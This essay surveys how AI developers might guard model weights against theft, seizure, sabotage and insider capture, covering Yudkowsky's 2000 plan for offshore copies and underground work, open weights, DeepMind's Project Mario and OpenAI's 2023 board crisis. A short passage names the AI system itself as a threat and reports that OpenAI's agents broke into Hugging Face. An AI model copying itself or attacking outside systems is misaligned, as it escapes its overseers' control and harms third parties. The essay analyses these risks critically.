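# Backups, physical security and contingency plans for developers of dangerous AI systems

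## What a developer would be protecting, and from whom

Some AI developers have believed they might build a system so powerful that a government, a rival company, their own owners or a criminal group would want to take it from them. They and their advisers have proposed keeping copies of the system in several places, being ready to move at short notice, guarding their sites, securing the model tightly, handing it over to a state, and writing emergency plans. These preparations conflict with one another more than a newcomer would expect, because of what the developer owns and the different ways it could lose it.

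### What there is to lose

The most valuable thing a developer has to protect is its model's weights. A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function, and the weights are the numbers inside it, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts until the outputs become useful. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described weights as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files," in a passage quoted by The Decoder, a technology news site.

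The policy research institute RAND (2024) focused its study of AI security on the weights because they hold the results of everything that went into training. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs and needs only the architecture, which is the design that determines how the weights fit together, and computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about three quarters of a word).

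The architecture is harder to guard than the weights because it is a small amount of information that many engineers need to know. It can leave the building, in RAND's phrase, "in the mind of an engineer," and a thief might even infer it from the weights. Research insights, the unpublished knowledge of which training methods work and which fail, are hard to guard for much the same reasons. Code is easier to guard than these but harder than the weights. It is stored in files, as the weights are, but the files are far smaller and many more people handle them.

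The last things to protect are hardware and staff. A data centre can't be copied, but someone could confiscate it or cut its power. Staff know things that were never written down, and attackers can also get in through them. Ladish and Heim say in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* that human operators are generally the weakest part of a computing system. They note that the paper on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some degree of access. Attackers can also target suppliers. Ladish and Heim give the example of the chip designer Nvidia, which lost data to a hacking group called Lapsus$, some of whose members were apparently teenagers.

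The possible attackers range from teenagers to armies. RAND lists 38 methods of attack, including password guessing, bribery, extortion, armed break-in and military takeover, and grades defences from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest attacker they can stop. Ladish and Heim judge that holding off ordinary criminals is difficult but feasible, while holding off a capable state is extremely hard. They add that what matters is whether a state believes the technology is decisive, even if it is wrong. A developer's own government is a separate problem. RAND mostly assumes a foreign intelligence service working in secret, and warns that defence will be significantly harder for organisations in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating domestically.

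### Five ways of losing control

A thief can copy an AI system while the developer keeps the original, and the developer may not notice. The obvious precaution is to keep few copies in few places. RAND recommends centralising them on a limited number of monitored systems, and calls this a prerequisite for many other controls. But centralising the copies also makes the AI system easier to seize or destroy.

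In a seizure, someone else takes control of the system by force, legal order or corporate power. A team that fears this might keep a copy in another country, beyond its own government's reach. But that copy can make theft easier, because it needs its own administrators, guards and network. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data". OpenAI faces a commercial version of the same difficulty in its programme for other countries, and acknowledges in the programme's security policy that some advanced models may be too risky to deploy in certain environments.

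Sabotage is deliberate damage to the system, its data centres or its training, without stealing the system. Recovery depends on backups and on somebody who can reach them when the normal systems are down, but emergency access of this kind can also help a thief. Experts told RAND that even well-defended organisations may give a few people "break glass" access for emergencies or legal compliance, sometimes to every relevant encryption key. RAND found this particularly worrying because such access bypasses the other defences, and because some of the departments that hold it know little about technology.

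Capture by an owner or insider happens when someone with a legitimate position in the project uses that position to take over the system. The boundary with seizure is not sharp, since a parent company that replaces the management could count as either. Capture is distinctive because the person already has access. A common safeguard is to require several people to approve any sensitive step. If three of five keyholders must agree before anyone can open the store of weights, no single executive can take them. However, an opponent who arrests three keyholders locks the project out of its own weights without touching a computer, so the protection against capture makes sabotage easier.

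The last threat is the system itself, which might copy itself elsewhere, or break out of a test environment and attack other people's computers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI responded by pausing research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. A developer that expects more such incidents would want a single command that stops every run at once, but a saboteur would also want to use that command.

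### Which of these a backup helps with

Security engineers group their aims under confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, published in 2004 by NIST, the American standards agency, takes these terms from a federal statute. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see or obtain the information. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it. Availability means that those entitled to use it can do so. The standard, as quoted by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, describes a loss of availability as "the disruption of access to or use of information or an information system."

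Theft breaks only confidentiality. Sabotage breaks availability, or integrity if the attacker secretly alters the weights instead of wrecking the machines. Seizure can break both confidentiality and availability, because someone else gains the system and the developer loses it. Capture and actions by the system itself fit this scheme badly, because all three aims depend on a settled view of who is authorised. A chief executive who uses the model for private ends, for example, may have every authorisation the company can issue.

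A backup protects availability. It also helps somewhat with integrity if nobody has tampered with it, because engineers can compare the working weights with the stored ones and restore them. It doesn't protect confidentiality, since it can't undo a theft and each extra copy is another that could be stolen. If someone seizes the system, a surviving backup lets the developer run it again, but the party that seized it still has it. Whether this is better than the developer losing the system outright depends on who seized it and what the developer does next.

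RAND's study covers only the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and leaves out the protection of integrity and availability. Its argument for keeping few copies is about confidentiality, so it does not establish how many backup copies a developer should keep in case of a fire or missile strike. The study does, however, include backup and recovery tools in its most basic set of measures.

Confidentiality and availability also conflict in routine work, not only during an attack. Models must be accessible online to be useful, as OpenAI argued in the statement The Decoder reported, but that access exposes them to attackers. Isolation has drawbacks too. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote that stricter research environments had brought "great cost and delays" to its work.

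### How large the asset is

The companies with the most capable closed models rarely publish the models' size, but Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, can serve as a public comparison. Mistral released its weights for anyone to download on 29 October 2026, so guarding an individual copy has been pointless since then. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) puts the model at about 1.05 trillion parameters, which are the numbers learned during training.

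The model's 1.05 trillion parameters take up about 1.05 terabytes at one byte each, or 2.1 terabytes at two bytes each, a common format for training. A pocket-sized portable drive can hold either version. The most advanced closed models may well be larger, since Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* ranks this model only fifth among those with published weights on a general index of ability. Drives holding a model five times the size would still fit in a small bag.

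Anyone content with a rougher copy can shrink the file by storing each number less precisely. Unsloth, a company that makes software for running models on local machines, has published several such versions. In Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4* the company reports how often each version agrees with the full model on the likeliest next token:

| Version | File size | Memory to run it | Agreement with the full model |
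|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,115 GB | 1.2 TB | no figure |
| 4-bit | 605 GB | 630 GB | 97.8% |
| 2-bit | 378 GB | up to 390 GB | 95.6% |
| 1-bit | 233 GB | 256–270 GB | 90.6% |

These are the vendor's own measurements. The smallest version's first choice differs at roughly one token in eleven. A different word is often no worse, but such differences could add up over a long programming task.

Running the model takes much more than a drive. Mistral Large 4 divides its work among 128 specialised sub-networks, but only four of them and one shared sub-network operate at each step, according to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Each step therefore uses only about 52 billion parameters. The next step may use different sub-networks, though, so in normal use the whole model has to sit in fast memory. Every example in Mistral's own documentation uses eight graphics processors, and Lautier says the 4-bit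 version needs four of Nvidia's data-centre chips.

However, staff at Hugging Face ran the model on a single Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, according to Spider's Web. They must have used a version compressed below 4 bits, since the 4-bit file alone would not fit. It produced about 15 tokens, or eleven words, a second, which is faster than most people read. One person can therefore use a stolen model of this size on a shop-bought computer, but a company with a million customers, or a state that wants thousands of copies working in parallel, still needs a data centre.

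Someone who wants to hide the system can easily conceal the file but would struggle to conceal large-scale use of it. A drive in a bank vault emits nothing and draws no power, but the model on it isn't running. Running it at scale requires servers, generates electricity bills, and probably involves a cloud provider with its own records.

The time a thief needs to get the 1.05-terabyte file out depends on the speed of the connection. An ordinary one-gigabit connection at full speed would carry it in about two hours and twenty minutes. If the only exit from the weight store passes one megabit a second, the transfer takes 97 days. RAND counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for defenders for this reason, and its stricter benchmarks include hardware limits on how fast data can leave. An intruder who could compress the model before sending it would cut the 97 days to about 22, but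 would have to run a conspicuous job inside the network under attack. Limits on the connection also don't stop an employee who can plug a drive into the right machine.

A team that wants to move can carry its trained model through an airport on a drive, but it would leave behind nearly everything that produced the model. According to Lautier, Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its European data centres. With the drive and eight processors, the team could run the model, study it and adapt it to some extent, but could not train its successor. Its copy would stay much the same while rivals with intact data centres continued their work.

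### The positions that follow

People who accept most of these facts still disagree about what to do. Those who most fear theft would keep few copies behind strong defences. Those who doubt that any company can withstand a hostile state would give the system to a government, or have a group of governments direct the project that builds it. Others rely on published rules, outside audits and law. They can cite a SecurityWeek report that signs a coming model might cross the "critical" cyber threshold in OpenAI's safety framework contributed to a pause in some of its training. Developers who see their parent company or surroundings as the danger would leave the company or move to a protected site. Those who most fear losing everything in a single raid or court order would spread copies across several places and keep a team ready to follow them.

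## Spreading copies and being ready to move

A project that exists in many places is hard to stop, because a police raid, a court order or a new law usually reaches only some of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who was then 20, used this idea in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), which he believed was the first complete plan for creating a machine more intelligent than people. He proposed storing the project's materials in several countries, moving abroad if laws became unfavourable, and continuing in secret if governments banned the work. He also wanted the engineers to be free to leave with the code if their board interfered. People who want AI to run on decentralised networks, or who publish their models' weights, now rely on some of the same reasoning.

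### Why delay was the danger

Yudkowsky's main fear at the time was nanotechnology, building machines at the scale of molecules. He expected it to produce weapons that could kill everyone, and he thought a superhuman AI was the best chance of preventing this, so the AI had to come first. His middle estimate for the arrival of nanotechnology was 2012, which he later moved to 2010 or earlier. He expected AI, at its pace then, to arrive around 2020. In his announcement of the plan, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he gave 2010 as the target date, and in the plan itself he said 2005 would be better.

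The machine was to be a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can repeatedly redesign itself, using each improvement to make the next. Yudkowsky thought this was too much work for any one team. He wanted volunteers to build the core as open-source software, which anyone may read, use and change, and companies to build an industry on top of it. He chose open source for speed, but it would also have left copies of the code on every contributor's computer, and no court could have collected them all.

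On these assumptions, a law that delayed the project by five years could lead to human extinction. Yudkowsky wrote that people could not "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get", meaning the creation of an intelligence greater than human intelligence. The preparations against government are urgent mostly because of his fear of nanotechnology, so a reader who doesn't share that fear will find them hard to justify.

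### Preparing for a hostile government

Yudkowsky did not expect the United States to ban AI research completely unless the Singularity became a major public issue. He thought bans on government funding or rules requiring public disclosure were more likely. But he could imagine a few laws that would make the work so inconvenient that the project would have to move to Australia or, "if necessary, China." He declined to describe them.

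The backups were for this move. Yudkowsky wanted copies of all the project's materials in several offshore locations, so that nobody could prevent its members from taking their information with them. The copies had to be outside the reach of the government causing the trouble, so a copy in the next town, which would protect against a broken disk or a fire, would not be enough. He asked the organisers only to bear the possibility of moving in mind, not to be ready to leave at a minute's notice.

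If there were a complete ban, he proposed that the project switch from a public, central administration to an anonymous, distributed one. Programmers would send in their code using PGP, a program for encrypting and signing messages, and the project would protect their identities. Here too he advised against doing all the work in advance, since it might prove unnecessary, but he wanted people to remember the possibility while organising the project and writing the software. He also suggested promoting encryption across the internet, whether governments liked it or not, in case the project later needed to spread its computing over many machines.

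His plans for dealing with patents show most clearly how this would work. An American patent lasted 20 years, longer than he thought the world had, so a single patent on a necessary algorithm could ruin everything. If a court barred the project from developing some component, anonymous programmers abroad would write it and place it on, say, a Chinese or Russian server. The institute running the project would publish only the component's address and a signed checksum, a short code computed from the file that lets a user's computer confirm nobody has altered it. The installation program would then fetch the component automatically.

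Yudkowsky expected a judge to be sceptical of this, so he proposed distributing a range of harmless optional components in the same way from the beginning. A court would then have to object to a common technique rather than to one obvious evasion. He admitted that users might still be legally liable and that some large companies would be scared off. The project would go more slowly, but he thought it would survive on people who weren't rich enough to be worth suing.

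However, even this arrangement is partly centralised, because somebody has to decide which version of the code is safe and sign it. A government that can't find the anonymous programmers may still find the person who holds the signing key, and could force that person to approve an altered version. Several signers in different countries would be harder to coerce, but users would then need to know whom to believe when the signers disagreed. Anonymity also makes it difficult to know whether a contributor is a volunteer or an employee of an intelligence service.

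Yudkowsky's only recommendation for dealing with opponents who might break the law was to locate the working sites where the police were principled enough not to "look the other way". This fits badly with the other measures, because police can protect a site only if it has an address and a lawful purpose, and a project that has gone underground has neither. If the opponent is the government, it also commands the police.

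He also planned a set of copies to survive a nuclear war, which he thought nanotechnology, or even the prospect of it, might set off. He thought Australia had a good chance of surviving such a war. Under what he called the Australian Backup Initiative, the project would record its basic research and detailed techniques in a form and place likely to outlast the war. He also considered a time capsule meant to last through a thousand years without civilisation. These copies are closer to an ordinary backup, since they protect the knowledge from destruction but don't restrict who can get it.

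### Whether the threat to leave would work

Yudkowsky hoped that being ready to move might make the move unnecessary. Legislators might decide not to pass a ban if they could see that it would only send the project overseas and hurt their own country's industry. But he gave this "some slight chance" and added that the project really had to be ready to go.

He was right to expect little from the threat. It might influence a legislator who thinks of AI as a source of jobs and taxes. But a legislator who thinks AI could kill people would learn that the project intends to continue where she has no influence, which gives her a reason to act before it leaves. She could have the computers impounded, or try to agree on common rules with the countries the project might move to. The threat also gets weaker each time the project carries it out. A team that has left America for Australia, and Australia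 for China, has nowhere left to threaten to go, so its last host can demand whatever it likes.

Others on the mailing lists where Yudkowsky discussed his ideas doubted that bans were as futile as he believed. He had written earlier that "Trying to suppress a dangerous technology only inflicts more damage." In September 1999 a participant in the discussion *Re: Principle of Nonsuppression* called this defeatist. He argued that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons had been a great idea, and that humanity would probably not have survived without it. He did not expect the American military to give up its research because of a civilian ban. He thought alarming the public and the government would more likely lead to tighter security around the projects, which would buy time.

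The comparison with nuclear weapons is much easier to defend now than it was in 1999, because the leading AI models are trained in large data centres. A country that wants a bomb needs large plants to make the material, and inspectors can look for those. In 1999, an AI project seemed to need only programmers and ordinary computers.

In *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas* (October 2000), another participant questioned the plan to go underground, asking whether bands of hackers scattered across the planet and hidden by encryption would build AI if governments controlled the research. He thought the task was orders of magnitude harder than any open-source project of the day, with a much more distant reward. This is a good objection, because Yudkowsky's own argument for open source was that interesting ideas and visible success would attract more programmers. A secret project has to give up most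 of that publicity, so it would lose helpers just as the work became dangerous.

### A board that might lose its nerve

Besides the government, Yudkowsky feared the people who would legally control the project. He described a "nightmare scenario" in which the engineers tell the board of directors that the seed AI is nearly ready to run. The directors, donors who once thought the idea sounded exciting but never took it seriously, panic. They might meddle with the design and demand fixed rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which Yudkowsky considered unworkable. A board might even abandon AI research for something else long before the AI was nearly ready.

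The engineers could not solve this by appointing themselves as the board. Yudkowsky understood that American law limited how many employees could sit on a charity's board, with California allowing up to 49%. He expected to be a director himself, but noted that he could be outvoted or "hit by a truck". He also thought it would be unsafe to take all the power himself, even if the law allowed it, because power gathered in one place is "ready to be taken away and used against you."

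His remedy was to let the staff leave and take the project with them. Their contracts would allow them to resign together and join another organisation without penalty. The institute could not withhold the code, because it was open to everyone. The institute would publish its accounts and anything else that would not hurt anyone, and departing staff would have the right to use what remained private, such as contact lists. For information that someone might abuse, he suggested requiring at least ten staff members to request it jointly.

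He acknowledged that leaving would be hard. The old institute would keep its reputation, its grants and the web address that volunteers knew, and the engineers would have to persuade at least one major donor to follow them, especially if they needed a supercomputer. The board would keep its ordinary power over salaries. The right to leave was for a final emergency, and would limit how badly the board could damage the project. Without such a right, staff who fall out with an owner have to negotiate for independence, as DeepMind's leaders later tried to with Google.

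The remedy's weakness is that it works equally well for any group of engineers. Careful engineers can leave a reckless board, but if a board orders a halt because it has discovered a danger, engineers who disagree can also take the code and carry on elsewhere. Yudkowsky accepted this because he believed the engineers were the right people to decide. He thought someone who knew the AI intimately was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal", and wrote that this was enough for him.

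According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki page that Issa Rice started, Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, and by 1 September he had declared large parts of the plan obsolete. In a note at the top of the plan, he explained that a better understanding of seed AI might allow a private team to build one with fewer resources. The institute therefore no longer planned to use open-source development, and might not need to create an industry. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than expected.

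The note doesn't mention the offshore backups, and a team with private code could keep copies abroad as easily as one with open code. But the engineers' exit depended on the code being open. Once the institute keeps its code private, it can refuse to hand over a copy, and staff can take the project with them only if their contracts allow it.

### Decentralised networks and open weights

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, has pursued a different form of dispersal. In 2017 he helped found SingularityNET, an online marketplace where developers offer AI programs as services and customers pay for them in digital tokens. He argues that no single company or government should control advanced AI, and the network is his attempt to build it without a central owner.

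The marketplace keeps its register of services and its payments on a blockchain, a record that many independent computers hold in identical copies, so a raid on one office cannot erase the register. The AI programs themselves run on separate servers that each developer owns or rents, and the police can switch those off. A service would then stay listed but stop working, unless somebody else had a copy of the program and enough hardware to run it.

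Publishing a model's weights is the most extreme form of redundancy, because anyone can download them and nobody can recall them. Mistral Large 4 is now on an unknown number of private drives, so a fire in Mistral's data centre wouldn't destroy it. A government that took over the company would get the same weights that anyone with enough storage can download.

This protection covers only what the developer has already published. If the government closes the data centre, the existing model remains available but its successor never appears. Companies with the most capable models have also tended to keep them closed, so the public copies are usually of weaker models. A state gains little by seizing a closed model if open ones are only a few months behind, but it may gain a great deal if they are years behind.

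In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom judged the short-term effects of openness mostly beneficial, and thought it could make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. He worried that later, if developers share their source code and science, rivals will stay so close together that the leader can't stop to make a system safer without being overtaken. He was more favourable to openness about safety techniques and a project's goals, which does not narrow the leader's advantage in the same way.

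Bostrom's argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use open release as protection from seizure. Publishing a model makes seizing it pointless because nobody then has exclusive possession. But exclusive possession of the best system is also what allows a developer to wait. A team that publishes its model to keep it from a bad government gives it to that government and everyone else.

In his rules for planning, Yudkowsky advised assuming that at least one person in a large group will take the action you are worried about. If a million people download a model that could help someone build a weapon, the developer has to plan for the worst of them. It can publish an improved version when it finds a fault, but it can't make anyone delete the old one. People can also retrain their copies to remove the safeguards.

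### What a project can take with it

Moving an AI project to Australia was conceivable in 2000 because the project could be very small. Yudkowsky thought about $100,000 would be enough to start, with $300,000 available to keep the work going for three years. He expected that to support two full-time programmers, one working on a new programming language and the other, himself, on the AI. Both people, their computers and the source code could have left the country on an ordinary commercial flight.

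Even then, the finished seed AI would need far more computing power than the institute could own. An earlier draft of the plan had spread the program over the internet, on computers belonging to the public, which would have been very difficult for anyone to seize. Yudkowsky abandoned this mainly because he expected public or government opposition. Running the AI on so many computers required publicity and would have given regulators a tempting target. He also thought too many things could go wrong. Instead, the institute would rent a supercomputer, and he hoped the vendors would either believe in the project or "turn a blind eye". Despite the preparations for escape, the decisive step would therefore take place on somebody else's machine, in a building the authorities could find.

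Moving has become harder since then, because a team would have to leave its training chips behind and couldn't buy thousands of replacements unnoticed. It could send the weights ahead, as Yudkowsky proposed to send his code, and have a data centre ready in another country. But that data centre would need power contracts, staff and chips, so the host government would know about it from the start and could make its own demands.

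The abandoned idea is still hard to carry out on ordinary computers. The 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 needs about 630 gigabytes of memory, so volunteers who each lent 16 gigabytes would have to connect 40 machines to run a single copy. Each machine would hold part of the model and pass its results to the next. If each transfer between homes took a twentieth of a second, the chain would need two seconds for every token, and a thousand-word answer would take about 44 minutes. The single Apple computer on which Hugging Face ran a more compressed version would take about a minute and a half. Better connections would help, and the chain could work on several requests at once, but it would stop whenever a volunteer switched off a machine, unless another machine held the same part. Training a new model this way would be even harder, since the machines would have to repeatedly exchange their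 changes to the weights.

A dispersed project can therefore expect to keep what it already has and use it on a modest scale. This helps a team that fears losing all its work, but it is much less useful to a team that needs to stay ahead of its rivals, as Yudkowsky thought his team would.

### Who decides that a project may not be stopped

Yudkowsky did not want the public to decide how to program the AI, or even whether to run it. He thought these were engineering questions, and that a vote would lead to worse answers, whether it was held among his own supporters or as what he called "a planetary plebiscite". If the engineers' choices became political, he argued, governments and television commentators would claim the right to correct them.

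The argument is reasonable for choosing an algorithm, but much less convincing for deciding whether to risk other people's lives, which knowledge of the program doesn't settle. A writer for The New Atlantis attacked the same attitude in Michael Anissimov, who became the institute's advocacy director in 2004. Anissimov had told a critic of the Singularity that "Just because you don't want it doesn't mean that we won't build it." The writer compared this to communism, arguing that a movement that regards its goal as necessary will sooner or later permit itself any means of reaching it. The comparison goes too far as a description of Yudkowsky's plan, which relies on lawsuits, moving abroad and encryption and contains no violence. But the complaint that nobody had authorised him to make the decision is fair.

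An offshore copy of an AI system gives its developers the same protection against a dictator as against an elected government with good evidence that the system is dangerous. If a dictator wanted the system to hunt down his opponents, few people would object to developers who sent its weights abroad and wiped their own disks. But the developers alone decide which kind of government they are dealing with, and they have strong reasons to think well of their own project.

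Yudkowsky's later career is evidence of how badly such a judgement can go wrong. According to Rice, he realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. When he wrote the plan, he was working towards a seed AI by 2005 if possible, and wanted nobody, including his own board, to be able to stop it. If the technology had been as close as he hoped, and the precautions as good, the project might have run the AI before he understood why it was dangerous.

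Yudkowsky's views on government changed more slowly than his views on AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he already warned that a failure to make an AI benevolent could have arbitrarily large consequences. Yet its table of contents put a minus sign next to regulation and relinquishment (giving up a technology), and a plus sign only next to selective support. His view of openness changed next. By 2017 he wanted a serious project to be able to keep its research inside a trusted group, and in 2018 his institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stopped publishing much of its work by default.

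Since 2023 he has argued publicly for a halt to the development of advanced AI. In an essay for *Time* that March, he called for an international agreement to shut down large training runs, track the chips and limit the computing power anyone may use, with no exception for governments or armies. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, its members should be willing to destroy it from the air. He and Nate Soares, the institute's president, argued for a halt at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

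Under such an agreement, a project that fled to Australia or China would face the same ban there. Yudkowsky once hoped that legislators would give up on a ban because developers could leave the country. He now thinks that, because they could leave, a ban has to cover every country they could move to.

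## Leaving the owner or retreating to a protected site

Yudkowsky wanted his engineers to be free to leave a bad board and take the code with them. The founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, did not have that freedom and spent about six years trying to negotiate their independence. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft and got what they wanted in less than a week. Earlier that year, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had told colleagues that the company would build a bunker to protect them.

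### What DeepMind's founders thought they had kept

Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind with two colleagues in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could do intellectual work at least as well as a person. According to Hodson's 2019 magazine article *DeepMind and Google*, he didn't have to sell the company, because it had plenty of cash and he had sketched out a plan to pay for its research by designing games. But Google, which bought DeepMind for $600 million, offered far more money and computing power, and Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would give him both and let him keep control.

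Before Google bought DeepMind, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that it gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created. Another source said all three founders sat on that board. If both sources were right, the purchase did not give Google the right to control DeepMind's AGI.

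However, the agreement covered only AGI, so the board's powers would not begin until somebody declared that AGI existed. That declaration might be delayed indefinitely, because AI systems have improved gradually and people who agree about what a system can do still disagree about whether to call it AGI. Google could use everything DeepMind made before the declaration.

A smaller case suggests that such promises could do little to bind Google. DeepMind's health division worked with British hospitals, and its head, the co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, wrote in 2016 that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services." He also set up an independent panel to review the work. In November 2018 Google took over the division, and Hodson found that the hospitals had only three days' notice. DeepMind replied that no contract would move to Google without the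 hospital's consent. One member of the panel had already resigned, reportedly because he thought the panel was mostly for show. Its chairman defended it as an unusually radical form of oversight.

### Project Mario

DeepMind's first safety board failed, and from 2015 the company's founders worked on a plan, called Project Mario, to gain independence from Google. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a book about Hassabis, covers the plan. The founders proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Google's parent company Alphabet, and three independents. They also considered a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful technology.

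If this board decided by simple majority, a decision would have needed five votes. Alphabet and DeepMind would have had three members each, so if they disagreed, either would have needed at least two of the three independents to win. Much would then have depended on who chose the independents and who could dismiss them. If the two companies agreed, their six votes could have overruled all the independents. The board would therefore have been useful if Alphabet wanted to misuse a system and DeepMind objected, but much less useful if both wanted to release a risky system because a rival was about to release one.

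In case Google refused, the founders obtained $5 billion in pledges from outside backers, including $1 billion from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019, so $5 billion would have covered seven and a half years of losses at that level. But losses had grown by about 30% a year since 2017, when they were £282 million, and at that rate the money would have run out in the fifth year. DeepMind would also have had to replace Google's computing power, and probably the fees it charged other Alphabet companies, which came to £54 million in 2017.

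The same $5 billion would buy very little independence now. Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* puts Alphabet's expected 2026 spending on AI infrastructure and related projects at around $205 billion, or $5 billion about every nine days.

Even with the money, the founders faced legal obstacles. Their employment terms limited their freedom to leave and start again, and Google had a claim to the research they had done as its employees. Researchers who resign keep their knowledge but can't take the code or the trained models, and their former employer may sue if they rebuild versions that are too similar. The founders also had a personal financial reason to stay. Hassabis's shares were probably worth around £100 million, and a source close to the company told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date when the founders could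 leave with full payment.

The founders did have the loyalty of many employees, who felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google. Google wanted these people at DeepMind rather than at Facebook or Apple. This may be why the negotiations lasted so long. But carrying out the threat to leave would have required hundreds of people to give up good salaries and access to Google's computers for a company that did not yet exist.

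Google ended the talks in April 2021. Hassabis told the staff on a video call, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). He said an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. According to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, Google thought independence made no sense after it had put so much money into the company. DeepMind said in a statement that it had merely explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy".

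Google's objection about money was reasonable, because it had paid for years of losses and the founders were asking it to keep paying while giving up much of its control. The founders could have insisted on the nine-member board in 2013, when they still owned the company and could refuse to sell, but by 2015 they could only ask for it.

### What happened to DeepMind afterwards

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to catch up with its competitors (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Hassabis was the combined unit's chief executive until August 2026, when he became its chairman. Google did not appoint another chief executive for the unit. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Sundar Pichai, Google's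 chief executive.

*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three DeepMind engineers who said that Google was partly absorbing the lab and moving power from London to its headquarters in Mountain View, California. Google disputed this, saying that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Both accounts can be true, because a laboratory can choose its own experiments and still have no say over what its owner does with the results.

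Google's dealings with the American military are a better test of the founders' original worry. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, later signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. At least one safety researcher resigned over the deal, and some of the London staff began trying to unionize. Nolan reports no change to the contract. If the board proposed under Project Mario had held authority over such uses, Alphabet would have needed two votes beyond its own three, or at least would have had to argue its case to people it could not dismiss.

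An independent DeepMind might not have had anything this important to vote on. Gemini depends on Google's chips and data centres, and by November 2026 its newest versions were again competing with rivals' best models. A separate company with $5 billion in funding might have fallen far behind, so that its board, however careful, would have governed a model few people wanted.

In July 2026, three weeks before he stepped down, Hassabis called for an American watchdog with the power to screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

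### Why the threat worked at OpenAI

In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Fortune (2025) attributed the decision to concerns about his leadership and communication with the board, particularly over AI safety. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, learned of the plan only moments beforehand. It quickly offered Altman a job, and OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him there.

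Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter saying they would quit unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Ilya Sutskever had taken part in the dismissal, but he signed too, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in it and would do everything he could to reunite the company. Altman was back within a week, and new directors soon replaced almost the whole board.

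The OpenAI staff had several advantages over DeepMind's founders. Microsoft already had money, lawyers and data centres, so nobody had to take a risk on a new company. Since nearly everyone signed, the board risked being left with a famous model and almost nobody to run or improve it. Google, by contrast, had thousands of other AI researchers and could have carried on without DeepMind, though not without loss. The OpenAI board also had no other business to fall back on.

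Because the board gave in, nobody found out how well the move would have worked. The staff could not simply have taken OpenAI's weights with them. How soon they could resume work would have depended on what Microsoft had the right to use under its contracts with OpenAI. Without those rights, they would have had to train new models, which Microsoft could afford but which would have taken months. A threat to leave can succeed even when leaving would go badly, if the other side expects to lose more.

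The staff were also threatening to join a large company, Microsoft, rather than seeking independence from one. Had they gone, the nonprofit board would have lost most of its influence over their work. The episode also reverses Yudkowsky's "nightmare scenario", in which sensible engineers escape from directors who have panicked. Here the directors were worried partly about safety, and the engineers defeated them because they could leave. Whether that was a good outcome depends on whether the board was right about Altman, which can't be settled by the number of signatures.

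Microsoft had already used its position as OpenAI's backer to limit what the company could do. OpenAI's charter included a "merge and assist" clause, which committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, any developer that came closer to building AGI safely. This was the main safety demand of Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, when Microsoft invested in 2019. Tech Brew, drawing on Amodei's notes, reports that he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any such merger. A team that uses another company's money to leave its owner may find that the new backer has similar powers.

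These interests can become tangled. Hoffman had pledged $1 billion to help DeepMind leave Google, and by November 2023 he was an investor in OpenAI and sat on Microsoft's board.

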